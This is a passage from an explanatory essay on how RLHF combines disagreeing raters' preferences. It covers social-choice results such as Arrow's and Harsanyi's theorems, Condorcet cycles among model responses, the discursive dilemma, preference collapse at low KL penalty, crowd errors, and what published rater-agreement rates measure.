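By independence, this smaller set would win again whenever people divided the same way on that pair. Independence also lets the set decide other pairs. If the set can force x above y, and everybody ranks y above z, then the result must rank x above z, even if everyone outside the set prefers z to x. The smaller set is therefore decisive too. Splitting it repeatedly eventually leaves one person, who is a dictator.

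A reward model accepts any combination of clicks and always returns a ranking, and nobody wants it to follow a single rater, but it violates independence. In the novel example, suppose rater 2 moves C to the top of her list and rater 3 moves it to the bottom. Nobody has changed their mind about A and B, but the cycle is gone, and the best-fitting scores now put A above B instead of level with it. The reward model's comparison of the blunt critique with the encouraging one therefore depends on what people think of the writers' group.

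Conitzer and colleagues conclude that independence is the condition to relax, because the alternatives are dictators, oligarchies and people with vetoes. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that asking for less than a full ranking, by requiring only strict preferences and not ties to be transitive, still gives some group of people full control when they agree and each of them a veto when they don't, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains.

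Giving up independence may not be a great loss, because where a rater places C may indicate how strongly she prefers A to B. But without independence, developers influence the ranking of two responses when they choose which other responses to show raters, even if every rater is honest and careful.

### Majority votes on linked questions

Majorities can also contradict each other when raters aren't ranking options. Suppose three raters all accept the rule that an assistant should refuse a request if the request is dangerous and refusing would reduce the danger, and should otherwise help. They apply the rule to a question about which cleaning products are unsafe to mix.

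| | Is the request dangerous? | Would refusing reduce the danger? | Should the assistant refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater follows the rule, but the majority's three answers break it. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. According to LSE's introduction, *Paradoxes*, research on it grew out of a legal example that Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager published in 1986. In *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory*, Mongin (2012) insists on separating the dilemma, which is the contradiction among the majority's judgments, from the legal problem, in which a court has to choose between voting on the reasons and voting on the verdict.

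The contradiction needs at least three linked statements. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, who would have to contradict herself for the two majority judgments to conflict. Three majorities may have no member in common, and in the table nobody holds all three of the majority's views. LSE states the general result from 2007 that majority judgments can contradict each other whenever the questions contain three or more statements that can't all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A" are three such statements, which is why List (2012) describes the dilemma as a generalization of Condorcet's paradox.

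For language models, the dilemma may be the more serious problem. Because a reward model scores each response, its ranking of responses to one prompt can't contain a cycle, but nothing similar keeps its scores consistent across prompts. If raters judge the three questions in the table separately, a reward model can learn the majority's answer to each. A model tuned on it will then answer that the request is dangerous and that refusing would help, but still comply with the request. A developer could instead collect votes only on the reasons, or write the reasons into a constitution, and have the model derive its verdicts from them. That restores consistency, but in this example it produces a refusal that two of the three raters oppose.

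### Cycles among many possible responses

A language model can answer a prompt in an enormous number of ways, which makes cycles harder to avoid. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025), accepted by the *Annals of Statistics*, Liu, Long and colleagues first work out when a reward model can represent a group's preferences. They require only that whenever a majority prefers one response to another, the preferred response has the higher score, by any margin. Assuming no ties, they prove that such scores exist exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle.

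A cycle rules out such scores. If there is no cycle, some response must beat all the others. Otherwise, every response would lose to another, and moving repeatedly from a response to one that beats it would eventually lead back to a response already visited, completing a cycle. One can then assign the scores by giving the unbeaten response the highest score, setting it aside, and repeating with the rest.

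Liu and colleagues also show that checking for cycles of three is enough to detect any cycle. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A, a majority must also prefer either A or C to the other. If it prefers C, then A, B and C form a cycle, and if it prefers A, then A, C and D form one.

Bradley–Terry training can fail to meet even this low standard. In an example from Xing, about 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C. These majority preferences contain no cycle and rank A first. Yet if each pair is equally common in the data, the best-fitting scores put B above A, because B's large win over C raises its score so much (the Borda count works in a similar way). So when there are no cycles, a faithful set of scores always exists, but training may not find it.

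The second main result of Liu and colleagues concerns how likely cycles are. They assume that each labeler ranks n responses by a kind of lottery, called the Luce model. Every response has a positive weight. A labeler draws her favorite with probability proportional to the weights, removes it, draws her second choice from the remainder in the same way, and so on. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C, she picks A first half the time and then B before C two times in three, so the ranking ABC has a probability of 1/3. Labelers draw independently. If there are at least three of them, and all the weights stay between two fixed positive limits however many responses there are, then

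P(at least one Condorcet cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · exp(−c₂ · n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that depend on the number of labelers and the limits on the weights. The chance of a cycle approaches certainty exponentially fast as responses multiply.

If three labelers each rank three responses at random, there are 6³ = 216 equally likely combinations of rankings, and 12 of them, or 1 in 18, produce a cycle. If the labelers instead rank 30 responses at random, those responses can be divided into ten separate groups of three. Each group has a 1-in-18 chance of containing a cycle, so the chance that all ten avoid one is (17/18)¹⁰, or about 56%.

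| Responses | Chance of at least one cycle is no less than |
|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% |
| 30 | 44% |
| 90 | 82% |
| 300 | 99.7% |

These figures are minimums because they ignore cycles that cut across the groups. When rankings are completely random, adding labelers doesn't make cycles less likely. With three responses, the chance of a cycle rises as labelers are added, then levels off just below 9%. But if the weights all differ, enough labelers make a cycle among any fixed set of responses very unlikely, because the majority preferences come to match the order of the weights.

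A cycle somewhere among 300 responses may be harmless if it involves only bad ones. Liu and colleagues give an example of four responses in which three form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. But under the same assumptions, the chance that any response beats all the others also falls towards zero. With three labelers it shrinks roughly like 1/√n, and with many labelers more nearly like 1/n. (Liu and colleagues see this as good news for Nash learning, an alternative to reward models that would then keep several responses in the output.)

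All of this depends on the lottery. Because the weights are bounded, even the worst response, which might be gibberish, keeps some minimum chance of beating any other. More importantly, a labeler's choice between two responses is independent of her choice between another two. A real person who prefers the blunt review of a novel will probably also prefer the blunt review of a business plan, and such regularities can make cycles much rarer.

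A reward model converts each response into a list of numbers, called a representation, and gives responses with the same list the same score. Dong and colleagues prove that its prediction error, beyond what is unavoidable, has two parts. One comes from differences that matter to people but are missing from the representation. The other arises because a single score can't fully fit people's preferences over the differences that remain. They measured both parts on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and judgments of chatbot answers. As the representations became more detailed, the first part fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Better reward models may therefore run into more of this incoherence. Preferences like those in Xing's 60-60-88 example also contribute to the second part, however, so it isn't a count of cycles.

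### Adding up strengths of preference

Arrow's procedures use only people's rankings. A procedure that also used how strongly people felt could add up those strengths and rank the options by their totals. That ranking could never contain a cycle, because the totals are numbers. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that, under fairly mild assumptions, adding is the only way to combine people's preferences.

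His theorem is about lotteries, such as a 50% chance of response A and a 50% chance of response C. It assumes that each person's preferences among lotteries follow the standard theory of rational choice, in which people maximize expected utility, and that the group's preferences do too. It also assumes that if every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice:

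W(x) = w₁·u₁(x) + w₂·u₂(x) + … + wₙ·uₙ(x) + constant

Here uᵢ(x) is person i's utility from outcome x, and wᵢ is that person's weight. If the group must also prefer one lottery to another whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the other, the weights can all be positive. The proof uses the fact that a lottery's expected utility is an average over its outcomes. Mixing two lotteries therefore mixes each person's utility and the group's utility in the same proportions. A quantity that depends only on the individual utilities and always mixes in this way has to be a weighted sum of them.

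Lotteries also measure how strong a preference is. If rater 1 from the novel example thinks B for certain is exactly as good as an 80% chance of A and a 20% chance of C, then B is 80% of the way from her worst response to her best. On a scale from 0 to 10, the three raters' preferences might look like this.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Rater 2 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
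| Sum | 16 | 18 | 13 |

The majorities still form a cycle, but the sums rank B first, then A, then C. However, the scale from 0 to 10 was arbitrary. If rater 3 cares three times as much about the matter, her numbers become 18, 0 and 30, and C wins with 33. Her choices among lotteries would be the same either way, so we can't tell from them which version is right. Arrow rejected this solution because he thought adding one person's utility to another's makes no sense. That seems too strong, since people compare one another's utilities all the time, for instance when a family decides whose turn it is to choose a film. But somebody has to set the weights, and Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine what they should be.

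Raters' clicks don't record strength of preference. Bradley–Terry scores fitted to those clicks measure how predictably people choose one response over another, not how strongly they prefer it. If every rater picks the response without a spelling mistake, the fitted gap will be very large, even if none of them cares much about spelling. Developers could ask raters how strongly they feel, but they would still have to decide whether one rater's "much better" means the same as another's.

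### Preferences along one line

In 1948 the economist Duncan Black found a different solution, which needs only rankings. It applies when the options can be arranged along a line and each person likes an option less the further it lies from their favorite point in either direction. Black called such preferences single-peaked. If the novel's author could get only a gentle, a balanced or a blunt review, most raters' preferences would probably be single-peaked.

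With an odd number of voters, single-peaked preferences never produce a majority cycle. If the voters are lined up by their favorite points, the middle voter's favorite beats any gentler option, because she and everyone on the blunter side of her prefer it, and together they are a majority. It beats any blunter option for the same reason. When preferences over three options are single-peaked, nobody ranks the middle option last. Morreau (2025) points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem* that in the cycle every response is somebody's last choice, so no ordering of the responses can make those preferences single-peaked.

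Real responses differ in accuracy, length, tone and caution at once, and these differences can produce cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructs artificial cycles to test reward models designed to represent them. It starts from responses with separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and picks three so that each one beats another on a different quality. This method changes the standard of comparison from one pair to the next. Raters may sometimes do the same, but the artificial cycles don't show how often. When raters mostly care about one thing, such as whether an answer is correct, cycles are unlikely.

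### How often majorities cycle

Cycles are rare in political elections. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, collected ranked ballots and checked for a Condorcet winner.

| Type of vote | Number | Share with a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| US ranked-choice elections | 538 | 99.6% |
| Scottish council elections | 1,070 | 98.7% |
| Australian elections | 328 | 100% |
| Online polls | 22,309 | 73.6% |

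One of the two American exceptions was a 2022 school board election in Oakland, California. Mike Hutchinson beat Nick Resnick by 299 votes, Resnick beat Pecolia Manigo by 557, and Manigo beat Hutchinson by 46.

These shares measure cycles imperfectly, because an election with a winner can have a cycle among the losers, and one without a winner may only have a tie. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) helps to separate ties from cycles. In its large collection of rankings, which includes sports results as well as votes, 86% had a Condorcet winner and another 8% had an option that tied at least once but never lost. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to at least one other, so there must have been a cycle. For rankings of cities, that share was about 35%.

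Preference data for language models looks more like the online polls than like the elections. The polls with a winner had nine options and 33 voters on average, while the average American election had five candidates and about 70,000 voters. In small groups, chance can decide a close comparison and create a cycle that the wider population doesn't have. Andrew Myers, who runs the polling service, found cycles in 17% of an earlier set of polls with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2% of those with 300 or more. A developer who wants to know what the public prefers could therefore remove many of the cycles found among a handful of raters by adding more raters. Completely random rankings would not produce such a drop, so real preferences seem to have more structure.

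The best data on AI responses comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that in one set of votes GPT-4 beat every other model selected for the study, although the preferences as a whole did not form a consistent order. Xing found a cyclic component in Arena votes that was too large to be sampling noise. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) examined 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores predict. Correcting for such errors barely changed the order of the leaderboard, so in this setting single scores rank the models about as well as a more complicated method does, even though they get the odds somewhat wrong.

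Those studies compare whole models over many prompts, and pooling prompts can hide cycles or create them. The theorem of Liu and colleagues is about responses to a single prompt, and none of these studies measures how often majority preferences cycle among such responses. Measuring this would require many people to compare every pair among three or more responses to the same prompt, but a typical preference dataset has one or a few judgments of a single pair for each prompt.

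AI judges also produce cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences about long answers, reports that individual judges' preferences formed cycles in 4.7% of testable cases for GPT-4o and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5. Developers have good reason to filter out such mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, treats cycles as inconsistency, and corrects or gives less weight to labels that conflict with a trusted reward model. But a cycle caused by careless clicking looks the same in the data as one caused by three people wanting different things. The trusted model gives each response a single score, so it can't represent a cycle caused by disagreement, and the filter will tend to remove both kinds.

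## The view that training erases minority opinions

Even when the reward model is faultless, the model tuned on it can hide disagreement. Suppose that a group's preferences contain no cycles and that the scores record exactly how many people prefer each response. A few lines of algebra show that, at the settings developers commonly use, the policy that does best on the RLHF objective still gives the majority's response almost every time.

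### The policy that RLHF aims for

The policy that maximizes the RLHF objective has a simple form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's probability under the reference model by the exponential of the response's score divided by β. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies his textbook, Lambert calls the result the "reward-tilted reference".

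To see why no policy does better, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the score:

r(x, y) = β · [log π*(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) + log Z(x)]

If one puts this expression into the RLHF objective, the terms containing the reference model cancel, which leaves

β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π*(·|x))

The first term does not depend on π. The second is zero when π equals π* and lowers the objective otherwise, so the objective is highest when π equals π*.

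In the first RLHF example above, A scored one point more than B. At β = 0.1, the formula makes A e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as likely as B, so the best policy gives B less than once in 20,000 answers.

### A divided group and two responses

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what this policy does with disagreement. Say that a share p of raters prefers response y to response y′. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce that share, which makes exp(r(y)) proportional to p, and exp(r(y′)) proportional to 1 − p. Dividing a score by β before taking the exponential is the same as raising the exponential to the power 1/β. The optimal policy is therefore

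π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The other response gets π_ref(y′) · (1 − p)^(1/β) in the same way. The result also covers direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains a model on the clicks without a separate reward model, because DPO has the same optimal policy.

With an even-handed reference model, which gives each response half the time, the majority's response gets the following share of the output.

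| Raters' split | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| 60 to 40 | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9999% |
| 55 to 45 | 55% | 60% | 88% | over 99.9999% |
| 51 to 49 | 51% | 52% | 60% | 98% |

At β = 1, the model reproduces the raters' split. At β = 0.1, a majority of four to one becomes 4¹⁰ to one, or about a million to one. Slocum and colleagues report that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises the raters' odds to a power between 10 and 100. At β = 0.01, the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time even when raters favor it by only 51% to 49%, a lead that another sample of raters could easily reverse.

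The result extends to more than two responses if Bradley–Terry scores fit the group's preferences, with p as the share of people who like a response best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey about the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With an even-handed reference model and β = 0.1, the tuned model would recommend the minimum wage 99.996% of the time and a basic income about once in 440,000 answers. The winning response doesn't need a majority. If 40% of people like one response best and two others are the favorites of 30% each, the first gets 90% of the output.

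Training can make everyone's preferred answer rare, not just the minority's. In the earlier example, neither the yes camp nor the no camp put the hedge first, yet it leads each plain answer by about 0.73 points. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often, then at β = 0.1 the tuned model hedges 99.9% of the time and gives a plain yes or no only 0.1% of the time. Users can still read both opinions if the hedge explains the case for each, but not if it declines to discuss the question.

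### What the reference model adds

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, introduced the term "preference collapse". Other researchers had mostly blamed the reward model for this collapse, either because one score can't express many people's preferences or because developers had trained it on too little data. Xiao and colleagues assume a perfect reward model and show that the tuned model still generally fails to match people's preferences, partly because the formula multiplies the reference model's biases into the result.

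They use the example of a user who asks for a drink suggestion. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the answer "coffee" to "tea", but the reference model suggests tea 90% of the time. At β = 1, the setting that reproduced the raters' split in the table above, the tuned model suggests coffee only 14% of the time, because the strong penalty keeps it close to the reference model. Lowering β to 0.1 weakens the penalty and raises coffee's share to 87%, which exaggerates the raters' majority. A β of about 0.16 would give coffee exactly 60%, but a prompt on which the reference model leaned differently would need a different β, and developers normally use one setting for all prompts.

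If the reference model gives a response zero probability, no finite score can raise it. Xiao and colleagues checked how lopsided reference models are in practice, using two small Meta models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and a public dataset with about 112,000 training comparisons. They generated two responses to each prompt and calculated how the reference model divided its probability between them. Very often it gave nearly all of the probability to one response. The reward model's preferences between the same responses were much less extreme.

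Xiao and colleagues measured the KL divergence between how the tuned model and the reward model split probability between the two responses in each pair. After standard RLHF, it averaged between 1.53 and 2.23 for Llama-2-7B, depending on β, and between 1.16 and 1.20 for OPT-1.3B. A single pair has a divergence of about 2.23 when the tuned model gives 99% to a response that the reward model gives 10%. A different penalty, which they designed to make the tuned model match the reward model, reduced these gaps but did not close them.

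The mismatch is large, but it is weak evidence that opinions disappeared. A model calculates a response's probability by multiplying the probabilities of its words, so a long response is nearly always far less probable than a short one, whatever opinion it expresses. Xiao and colleagues themselves suggest that differences in length may explain the lopsided probabilities. They also divided the reward model's scores by β before comparing, so their measure leaves out the exaggeration that a low β causes. The experiments mostly show how much of the reference model's lean remains after RLHF and don't test the percentages in the table.

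### Whether the direction of KL is to blame

A common explanation of collapse is that RLHF minimizes reverse KL, which is mode-seeking. An easy fix would then be to replace the reverse KL penalty with one that uses forward KL or another measure. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) supports this view, arguing that researchers have neglected alternatives to the mode-seeking penalty. It studies training with automatically checked answers, where models often get better at solving a problem in one attempt but worse at solving it in many.

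Xiao and colleagues had already found that such a replacement doesn't remove the bias. They showed that the reference model's probabilities multiply the result when the penalty uses any f-divergence, a family of measures that includes both directions of KL. Unlike the usual penalty, most of these measures also fail to reproduce the raters' split even at β = 1 with an even-handed reference model.

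GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, raise a more basic objection to the common explanation. A flexible enough model can copy its target under either direction of KL, so its diversity depends on the target, and at common settings the RLHF objective specifies a target that is already concentrated. If two responses are equally probable under the reference model and their scores differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, the better-scored response is more than 10⁴³ times as probable in the target, and a model that reproduced this target perfectly would show no visible diversity.

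Changing the penalty to forward KL, so that it becomes KL(π_ref ‖ π), changes the target as well. When every response has some probability under the reference model, the best policy is

π(y|x) = β · π_ref(y|x) / (Λ − r(x, y))

Here Λ is a number above the highest score, chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives the optimal policy under a forward KL penalty and finds the same condition on Λ. High-scoring responses have a small denominator, so they get a large share. If raters split 80 to 20 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the majority's response gets these shares under the two penalties.

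| β | Reverse KL penalty (standard) | Forward KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | 96.5% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9999% | 99.6% |

GX-Chen and colleagues are right that forward KL doesn't guarantee coverage, since at β = 0.1 the minority's share still falls from 20% to 3.5%. But the direction of the penalty matters more here than their argument might suggest, because under the standard penalty only one answer in a million is the one the minority prefers. *The Choice of Divergence* is therefore partly right about how much survives, although changing the divergence does not restore the raters' split.

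The strength of the penalty also determines which response ends up more probable when a high-scoring response is rare in the reference model and a lower-scoring one is common. The two are equally probable in the standard target when the difference in their scores equals β times the difference in their log probabilities under the reference model. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a simulation with two good responses. One scored 1.0, and the other scored 0.75 but was nearly seven times as common in the reference model. The formula predicted that they would be equally probable at β = 0.132. As predicted, the common response was more probable at β = 0.15, and the higher-scoring one was more probable at β = 0.10.

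If two responses have the same score, the formula leaves their relative probabilities as they were in the reference model, at any β and under either penalty. A group split evenly between two opinions may therefore get a model that mainly expresses one of them, because that opinion was more common in earlier training data. Weakening the penalty by lowering β won't make the rarer opinion more common relative to the other, because there is no difference in score to magnify.

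### Collapse beyond the target

Training may also concentrate the output more than the target requires. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, to produce either the number 1 or the number 2. Both earned the same reward, so the target kept the reference model's proportions. Yet across several values of β, every run but one ended with the model producing only one of the two numbers. Most of those runs settled on 1, which the model had favored before training. The rest settled on 2, which can't be attributed to the target, because training had removed the answer that was originally more common.

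Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation based on how the probabilities change during training. They study a simplified learner that raises its average reward by small, exact steps and has no KL penalty. For two answers i and j with probabilities pᵢ and pⱼ, they derive

d/dt log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ · aᵢ − pⱼ · aⱼ

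The left side is the rate at which answer i gains on answer j. The advantage a is an answer's reward minus the current average reward. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 20% of the time and wrong answers the remaining 40%, with a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones. The average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The right side is then 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, so the more common correct answer gains on the other even though both earn the same reward. Its larger share then makes the next update favor it more, other things being equal.

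Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective. That is true of their simplified learner, but collapse can take a very long time. As the wrong answers disappear, the advantage of both correct ones shrinks towards zero, and the gap between them grows more and more slowly. A KL penalty, which their equation leaves out, also pulls the proportions back towards the reference model's. In one of their experiments, however, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm trained on a grid with four equally good regions put most of its probability on just one, even with a bonus for variety. Random differences early in training probably matter as well, and could explain why some runs in the other experiment settled on 2.

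These papers also disagree about which part of the objective is to blame. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, because β controls both how varied the output is and how closely it follows the reference model. Sinha and colleagues blame the maximization of reward and say the penalty only counteracts it. When the reference model is even-handed, the arithmetic supports Sinha and colleagues, since strengthening the penalty brings back the minority's response and removing the penalty leaves only the top-scored one. When the reference model is lopsided, as in the coffee example, the penalty also does harm.

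### How close real training comes

All the percentages so far describe the best possible policy, but real training stops short of it. GX-Chen and colleagues provide some evidence of how far short. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a reward model, then counted how many distinct kinds of answer it gave to creative questions. The average fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one standard algorithm and to 3.88 with another, both well within the margin of error. A measure of variety in meaning fell by about an eighth, while variety in wording rose. None of these changes is close to a drop to one in a million. However, Alibaba had already tuned this model as an assistant, so it may have lost some variety before the experiment began.

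Developers can also stop training early on purpose, as Xiao and colleagues say OpenAI appeared to do. They argue that early stopping reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because training still moves toward a biased target. A limit on the total KL divergence also does little to protect any particular opinion. If the reference model gives a response half the time, dropping it completely adds only 0.69 to the divergence. Lambert says that developers watch the divergence during training because a very large value usually means a bug or a broken model, and a change of 0.69 would hardly stand out. A limit does restrict how many such choices can collapse at once.

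The value of β also varies, and it means little without the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. The table for two responses assumes scores that fit the raters' choices exactly. Xiao and colleagues point out that real reward models are often inaccurate and that β might correct for this. If a reward model made every gap between scores too small, a β below 1 would restore the gaps to their proper size. But a β of 0.1 would be the right correction only if the reward model understated every gap tenfold. Xiao and colleagues say that reward models typically overfit, meaning they follow individual clicks in the training data too closely, and this would normally exaggerate the gaps.

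Developers have recently moved towards weaker penalties. According to Lambert, the first work on RLHF for language models adjusted β automatically to keep the divergence near a chosen value. Developers now tend to use a small fixed β, such as the 0.05 in one open training library, or no KL penalty at all. The recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, two recent Chinese models, have none. When Lambert and his colleagues trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapse less severe but lowered the reward, so they removed it. Without a penalty, the objective is highest when the model always gives the top-scored response, and Xiao and colleagues note that the model would then always give the majority's preferred response, even if the split were 51 to 49. Most of these recipes are for tasks such as coding, where a program can check the result and nobody needs the model to preserve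 wrong answers. They would be more worrying if the scores were based on people's opinions.

Another reply is that the penalty rules out collapse altogether. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct and uses the same formula as Slocum and colleagues, so the disagreement is about what counts as collapse. With an 80-to-20 split and β = 0.1, a user would have to ask about a million times, on average, to see the response that one rater in five preferred, so in practice that response is no longer available to users. Xiao and colleagues also cite survey-style tests in which models often gave the dominant opinion more than 99% of the probability. A low β would be expected to produce this pattern, although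 other parts of training could too.

Slocum and colleagues accept that exaggerating the majority view somewhat can be useful. In the preference data they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this was random error. If so, a low β removes mistakes as a majority vote does. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, models did best at settings between standard training and a faithful copy of the raters' split. The formula contains only the share p, so it treats 20% of raters who misread the question the same as 20% who understood it and wanted something else.

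## Whether disagreement is error or a difference in values

When a tuned model drops an answer that one in five raters chose, the effect depends on why they chose it. If they made a mistake, dropping their answer makes the model more accurate, as the jury theorem predicts. If they wanted something different, the model no longer gives a fifth of its raters what they want, and hiring more raters won't help because the new ones will divide in the same way.

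People who are hopeful about pooling judgments and people who think training erases minorities disagree mainly about whether raters in the minority made errors or hold different values. Both groups can accept the mathematical result that RLHF at a low β turns a modest majority into near unanimity. Researchers can partly settle the dispute by experiment.

### When crowds get the answer wrong

Even if all disagreement were error, the majority could still be wrong, because averaging removes only errors that differ from person to person. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* gives two usual assumptions behind the wisdom of crowds, that people's errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and that people are right on average. Both can fail when everybody relies on the same cue. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement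 Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A link makes an answer look well researched, and adding more workers doesn't correct the mistake if none of them click on it.

Suppose voters share a cue that is sound on 70% of questions and misleading on the other 30%. Each voter is right 70% of the time when the cue is sound and 30% when it misleads, which averages to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%. If the voters' errors were independent, the majority of a large crowd would almost certainly be right.

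| Voters | Majority is right, independent errors | Majority is right, shared cue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 3 | 61.9% | 61.4% |
| 11 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| 101 | about 95% | just under 70% |

No crowd of these voters, however large, is right on more than 70% of questions. A large enough crowd follows the cue, so it is wrong whenever the cue misleads. The size of the majority can't be used to detect these errors, because voters split about 70 to 30 whether the cue is sound or misleading. If the reference model gives both answers equal probability and β = 0.1, RLHF would produce a model that gives the majority's answer 99.98% of the time, including on the 30% of questions where that answer is wrong.

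People also come to share errors when they see one another's answers. In a 2011 experiment, Jan Lorenz and colleagues had 144 people answer factual questions five times. Participants who saw other people's estimates moved closer together and became more confident, but the group as a whole got no closer to the truth. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people move towards the more common values, so a crowd that starts out biased converges further on the wrong value. In other experiments, however, exchanging estimates has made people more accurate.

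This probably matters more for the text a base model learns from than for raters' clicks. Writers read each other, and some repeat a popular claim because they assume others know better or because they are uncomfortable going against the crowd. *A normative theory of luck* describes how a popular claim can then become more popular until its popularity no longer reflects what people privately believe, so a claim on a thousand web pages may come from only a few independent judgments.

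Too little variety among raters has a similar effect. The chess models described earlier outplayed the players they learned from only when those players made different mistakes. At one stage of Anthropic's project, roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data. With so few people, collecting more judgments averages out their lapses of attention but not the habits they share.

Sometimes only a minority knows the answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes handling such cases by choosing the answer that turns out to be more popular than people predicted. In the paper's example, many people say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is a famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg.

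Say that 65% of people answer yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 35% answer no, and everyone also predicts how others will vote. The yes voters find the question easy and expect 90% to say yes. The no voters know the capital is Harrisburg but guess that most people don't, so they expect 75% to say yes. The average prediction is 0.65 × 90 + 0.35 × 75, or about 85%. Only 65% said yes, so "no" is the surprisingly popular answer, and it is correct. Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't reliably have helped, because people who have never heard of Harrisburg may be just as confident.

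The researchers tested the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, dermatologists' diagnoses and art prices. According to MIT, it made 21.3% fewer errors than a simple majority vote. Developers can't apply it to ordinary preference data, which don't include raters' predictions of what other raters chose. The rule also assumes that one answer is best. On a question of values, a minority's view could be surprisingly popular merely because the majority underestimates how many people disagree with it.

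### What the disagreement rates measure

Papers often quote a disagreement rate for preference data without making clear who disagreed with whom. Slocum and colleagues say that raters in Anthropic's dataset disagreed with each other 37% of the time, and *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) likewise describes the corresponding 63% as agreement among annotators. But the original Anthropic paper compares the crowdworkers' choices with those of Anthropic's own researchers.

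A disagreement rate of 23% is just as ambiguous, because two OpenAI papers report 77% agreement but compare different groups of people. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), the figure is how often hired labelers agreed with researchers about summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, it is how often labelers who had produced none of the training data agreed with each other.

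| Data | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI summaries | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI summaries | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| OpenAI summaries | Labelers with each other | 72% |
| InstructGPT | Labelers who produced training data | 73% |
| InstructGPT | Other labelers | 77% |
| Anthropic | Researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% |

Two people choosing at random between two options would agree 50% of the time, so none of these rates is very high. OpenAI's researchers agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with the labelers, so it is hard to blame the disagreement on careless workers. Hiring also affects the rates. For the summaries, OpenAI kept only labelers who agreed with its researchers often enough, while Anthropic did not select workers by agreement and hoped for what its paper calls the "wisdom of the crowd".

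An agreement rate can't show whether people made mistakes or wanted different things. Suppose everyone would prefer the same response in each pair on careful reflection, but each rater picks the other response by mistake one time in six. Two raters then agree 25/36 + 1/36 = 72% of the time. Now suppose nobody makes mistakes, and people all agree about 44% of the pairs but are evenly divided over the other 56%. Two raters again agree 72% of the time.

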